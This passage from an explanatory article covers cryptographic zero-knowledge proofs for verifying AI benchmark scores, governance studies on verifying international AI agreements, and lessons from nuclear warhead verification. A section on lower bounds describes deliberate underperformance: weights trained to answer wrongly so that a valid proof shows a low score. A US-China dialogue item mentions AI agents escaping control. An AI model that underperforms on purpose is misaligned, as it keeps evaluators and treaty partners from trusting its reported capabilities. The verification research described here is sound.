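B now knows that A fixed its weights before B wrote the questions, and that these weights, not an employee or another model, produced the 870 correct answers. B also knows the architecture, because FlashProve doesn't hide it, and can work out from it the most computation the model needs for an answer.

B still has to take several things on trust:

- **The cryptography and the checking program.** B can study both but can't rule out a flaw that nobody has found.
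- **Where the weights came from.** The proof shows that A has them. A could have licensed them, stolen them or built on somebody else's open model, so B can't conclude that A's staff could make the next one.
- **What A sells.** A's customers may be getting a different model unless A also proves some of the answers they receive.
- **Everything outside the test.** A model that is good at multiple-choice science may be poor at the work B's customers pay for.

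A takes a risk too. According to Song, the Lean proof of FlashProve's zero knowledge covers a single request, and nobody has yet formalized it for batches. FlashProve reaches its published speed by processing 24 texts at a time, so A would be giving a competitor 1,000 proofs without a Lean-checked guarantee that batched proofs hide its weights.

A third company, C, can check the same proofs and the dates in the public log, but not whether B secretly showed A the questions before A committed to the weights. Still, B gains nothing by making a competitor look good, so C has more reason to believe a test from B than one from A's friends.

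### At least this good

Write M for the set of all models that A has, and s(m) for the score of a model m. A proof for the committed weights θ establishes that

max s(m) ≥ s(θ), with the maximum taken over all m in M.

A developer can prove a lower bound on its ability with a single model that reaches the claimed score. To prove an upper bound, it would have to show that none of its models scores higher, and a rival has no list of those models.

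A could also do badly on purpose. It could train a copy of its 87% model to give wrong answers, commit to the copy and prove a score of 60%. The proof would be valid, because those weights do score 60%. A weak harness can also lower the score without any change to the weights. A valid proof of GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 would not have revealed that the model reached 99.9% in another harness.

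Developers choose which results to reveal, so two proved scores don't settle which developer is behind. If A proves 87% and B proves 81%, B may still have a better model that it prefers to keep secret.

A company that wants to impress customers or investors only needs to prove a lower bound on its model's performance. Governments may need an upper bound. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that countries may want to evaluate each other's models to confirm that capabilities are advancing slowly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers a rule under which a country shares access to its best models. To verify compliance, the other side would have to know that the country has no better models that it hasn't shared.

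### An account of every large computing site

Nobody can search the world for a secret file of weights, but training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips for months, and those are easier to find. Baker and colleagues therefore propose verifying that all large-scale computing has a known and permitted use, which they divide into four tasks. The table compares these tasks with the two kinds of claim and adds the problem of deliberate failure.

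| What B has to verify | For "at least this good" | For "no better than this" |
|---|---|---|
| The declared model produced the answers | yes | yes |
| The answers earn the claimed score | yes | yes |
| Known data centres did no large undeclared work | no | yes |
| No large data centres are hidden | no | yes |
| The developer did its best in the test | no | yes |

For the third row, inspectors could put power meters on the chips or record a random sample of the traffic between them. They would then compare the readings with the work the owner declared. If the declared work accounts for nearly all the chip-hours, too few remain for a large secret training run. Baker and colleagues say the methods for this analysis are incomplete, and expect them to leave sizeable margins of error.

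Hidden data centres are harder still. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for buildings, partly because developers are learning to train one model across many sites. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. If 5,000 of 2 million chips had gone to a secret site, inspectors would need to ask for only 1,200 at random to have a 95% chance of picking at least one missing chip. This works only if owners can't pass off one chip as another and the list of chips is complete, which it wouldn't be if some were smuggled or made in an undeclared factory.

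All the tasks have to succeed, because a cheat will choose the weakest point. If inspectors would catch 99% of false declarations but only 30% of hidden data centres, a state that wants to break the rules will hide a data centre, and inspectors will have about a 30% chance of catching it.

Even a complete account would leave gaps. Baker and colleagues deliberately exclude smaller amounts of computing, but a developer may need only a small amount to improve a finished model or build a better harness for it. A state could also steal a better model without training anything. Inspectors could at most conclude that nobody had the computing power for a training run much larger than the declared ones, which wouldn't rule out the existence of a better model.

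### When the two sides are states

The proof itself works just as well if A and B are governments, because B's cryptographers can write their own checking program and run it on B's own computers. With trusted hardware, B would probably have to rely on a foreign chip maker, and Scher and Thiergart warn that existing AI chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object to special verification chips on related grounds, arguing that an international agreement can't rest on one firm's supply chain.

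The agreement around the proof is weaker when a government, rather than a company, makes the claim. A company that lied about how it obtained its model can end up in court, where its staff can testify, whereas a government can classify the evidence and forbid its staff to talk. A government may also have access to the models of several companies and of its own laboratories, so B knows even less about what is in M.

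### The case for proofs, and three objections

The argument for zero-knowledge proofs is that B doesn't have to rely on an inspector or a third party's word. One problem with inspectors is that, in nuclear arms control, the host's representatives accompany them continuously, according to Baker and colleagues. An international agency takes time to set up and lacks a major state's intelligence services, though it might seem more neutral than a rival. A file of proofs avoids both sets of problems. In a domestic example from Enter.co, a regulator requires a company to prove that it serves only approved models, without showing the regulator its weights or hardware.

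One objection is that B's choice of test reveals its concerns. If a navy sends 1,000 questions about detecting submarines, the other side learns what the navy is worried about, and perhaps what it doesn't know. B can hide 100 questions that matter among 900 that don't, but the result is less precise. At a score of 87%, the margin of error is about 6.6 points on 100 questions, compared with 2.1 points on 1,000. An enclave would hide the questions completely, but B would have to trust hardware again. B could also test general skills that any country would care about, such as mathematics or programming, and judge for itself what the results imply.

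Relevance is a problem for every benchmark. A company's success depends on cost and reliability as well as accuracy, and a military system may depend more on sensors and training than on the model. Scher and Thiergart think that even if the security problems were solved, the science of evaluation would be too immature to establish many important properties of AI systems. Supporters of proofs can reply that B already bases decisions on announced scores and would be better off knowing which are true. B can also choose tasks closer to real use, but realistic tasks tend to be long, and FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens rules out most of them.

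The hardest objection to answer is that a side which gains from ambiguity will refuse to take part. A developer that is ahead may want its rivals to relax, and one that is behind may want them to believe its public claims. Economists have a partial answer, which assumes that proofs cost little and that every developer wants to look strong. Developers with the best models will then prove their scores. Observers will lower their opinion of the rest, which gives the best of the remaining developers a reason to prove theirs, and this repeats until silence suggests a weak model. The argument fails for a developer that would rather look weak. It also fails at present for any model whose strengths lie in long tasks, because the developer can truthfully say that no suitable proof system exists.

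Baker and colleagues point out that the parties to a treaty could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, or as a sign of one, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. That would help enforce an agreement, but both sides would first have to want one.

### Lessons from nuclear warheads

Arms control has a similar problem. When a state offers to dismantle a warhead, a rival's inspector has to confirm that it is genuine without learning how it works. Earlier proposals relied on information barriers, electronic devices that measure the warhead but hide the measurements from the inspector. In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, Barak, Glaser and Goldston (2014) object that either side might tamper with such a device or use it to spy. In their protocol, nobody records the secret measurements.

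Glaser and Goldston (2015) set out the steps. The host presents two objects, a reference warhead and the one under test.

1. In secret, the host loads two sets of neutron detectors with the "negative" of the picture that neutrons would make after passing through the reference warhead.
2. The inspector chooses at random which set goes behind which object.
3. A neutron source shines through both objects, and each detector adds the new neutrons to its preloaded count.

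In the simulation, the total for each detector is 5,000. If 3,200 neutrons would reach a detector behind the reference warhead, the host preloads that detector with 1,800. When the two objects match, every detector ends up at about 5,000 and the inspector sees a blank picture. Any difference between the objects shows up in the picture.

A host with a fake warhead could load one set of detectors with the fake's negative. But the inspector has an even chance of putting that set behind the reference warhead, where it would reveal the mismatch. After n rounds, the chance of catching the host is

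1 − (½)ⁿ,

or 50% after one round and about 97% after five.

An experiment followed in 2016, led by Sébastien Philippe of Princeton University, according to Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging*. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) describes how detectors without electronics confirmed that two stand-ins for warheads were identical without revealing their shape or composition.

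Much of this carries over to AI models. The host fixes something secret before the inspector makes a random choice, just as A commits to its weights before B writes the questions. The dispute over information barriers resembles the choice between enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs. An enclave handles the secret and relies on hardware to keep it from leaking, while if A sends a proof, B never receives the secret.

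A model is easier to verify than a warhead in three respects. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) call the warhead method template matching because it shows only that an object matches a reference, so inspectors need some other reason to believe that the reference is a real weapon. A model can demonstrate what it does by answering new questions, so B doesn't need a trusted example for comparison. The proof is also exact, whereas neutron counts vary at random, by about 71 in 5,000, which could hide a small enough change to a warhead. Finally, B can check a proof at home, while the warhead inspector has to be in the room.

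Unlike warheads, models can be copied. Dismantling a genuine warhead leaves a state with one fewer, but a state that deletes a model may have kept a copy, so B can't use proofs to count a rival's models or to confirm that one is gone.

Neither method detects what the host has hidden. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly, past negotiations concentrated on bombers, submarines and missiles and left out individual warheads, partly because inspecting them might expose secrets. Negotiators set limits on things that inspectors could easily count. The nearest equivalents in AI are chips and data centres, which have also been the focus of the governance studies.

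### How governance studies rank the methods

Baker and colleagues, in a RAND working paper based on the literature and 18 expert interviews, describe six largely independent ways to verify an agreement:

- security features built into AI chips
- devices that record the traffic between chips
- sensors that measure such things as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence services.

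To protect secrets, the paper relies mainly on trusted hardware and on small computing clusters that both sides guard. Its list of methods does not include zero-knowledge proofs. It considers methods that depend on people, such as whistleblower programmes, the most ready for use because they don't need new or complex technology. These methods draw on the many people who work on a frontier model. The papers on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini list 287, 529 and 1,254 contributors. As AI automates more of the work, fewer people may know enough to report a violation. The technical methods could give firmer evidence, but a determined state could probably evade them until researchers make substantial progress.

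Scher and Thiergart reach a similar view. They expect most of the methods they survey to need years of development, but argue that physical access to data centres can often substitute for missing technology. They too would use trusted hardware to authenticate a model evaluation.

These studies both appeared before FlashProve, and they judged zero-knowledge proofs by the work needed to prove a training run. The estimate that this would take 500,000 times as much work as the run itself has little bearing on A and B, who need proofs of only 1,000 answers. The studies' pessimism is out of date for that purpose, but it still applies to upper bounds, which need evidence about training and everything else the chips did.

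*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes that developers give an independent body cryptographic commitments to every saved version of a model, without revealing the weights. Each model would need approval before anyone used it, even inside the company, and approval could depend on a standard set of tests. In a discussion of the proposal, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, a contributor recommends verifying inference first, and auditing finished models until methods for verifying training are ready.

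Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that verification tools have to exist before negotiations begin, and cite earlier treaties as precedents. Nuclear and chemical weapons agreements came with declarations and inspections, while the Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 without a verification system. The precedents also show that states may not use the tools they have, since no state has ever invoked the chemical weapons treaty's procedure for inspections on demand.

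### Adoption so far

No developer has yet announced that it will prove its benchmark scores to a rival, and no laboratory, including Anthropic, currently plans to deploy FlashProve, according to UA.News. Ticong adds that Anthropic has not announced any integration with its commercial Claude services. Anthropic does see a use for such proofs in agreements between competitors. In a post quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026), it writes that they "could contribute to a toolkit for verifying compliance with AI pacing requirements".

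The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry described the same two steps. Neither account mentions cryptographic proofs. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested topics such as AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups.

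The Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes Bessent in November as expecting the United States and China to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Such an exchange would not require either government to let the other verify its test results.

Experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect a channel for reporting incidents rather than technical cooperation. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September summit's modest results may be close to the most that relations allow. He thinks the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says even the incident channel will last only if the two governments can protect the sensitive information they send through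 it.
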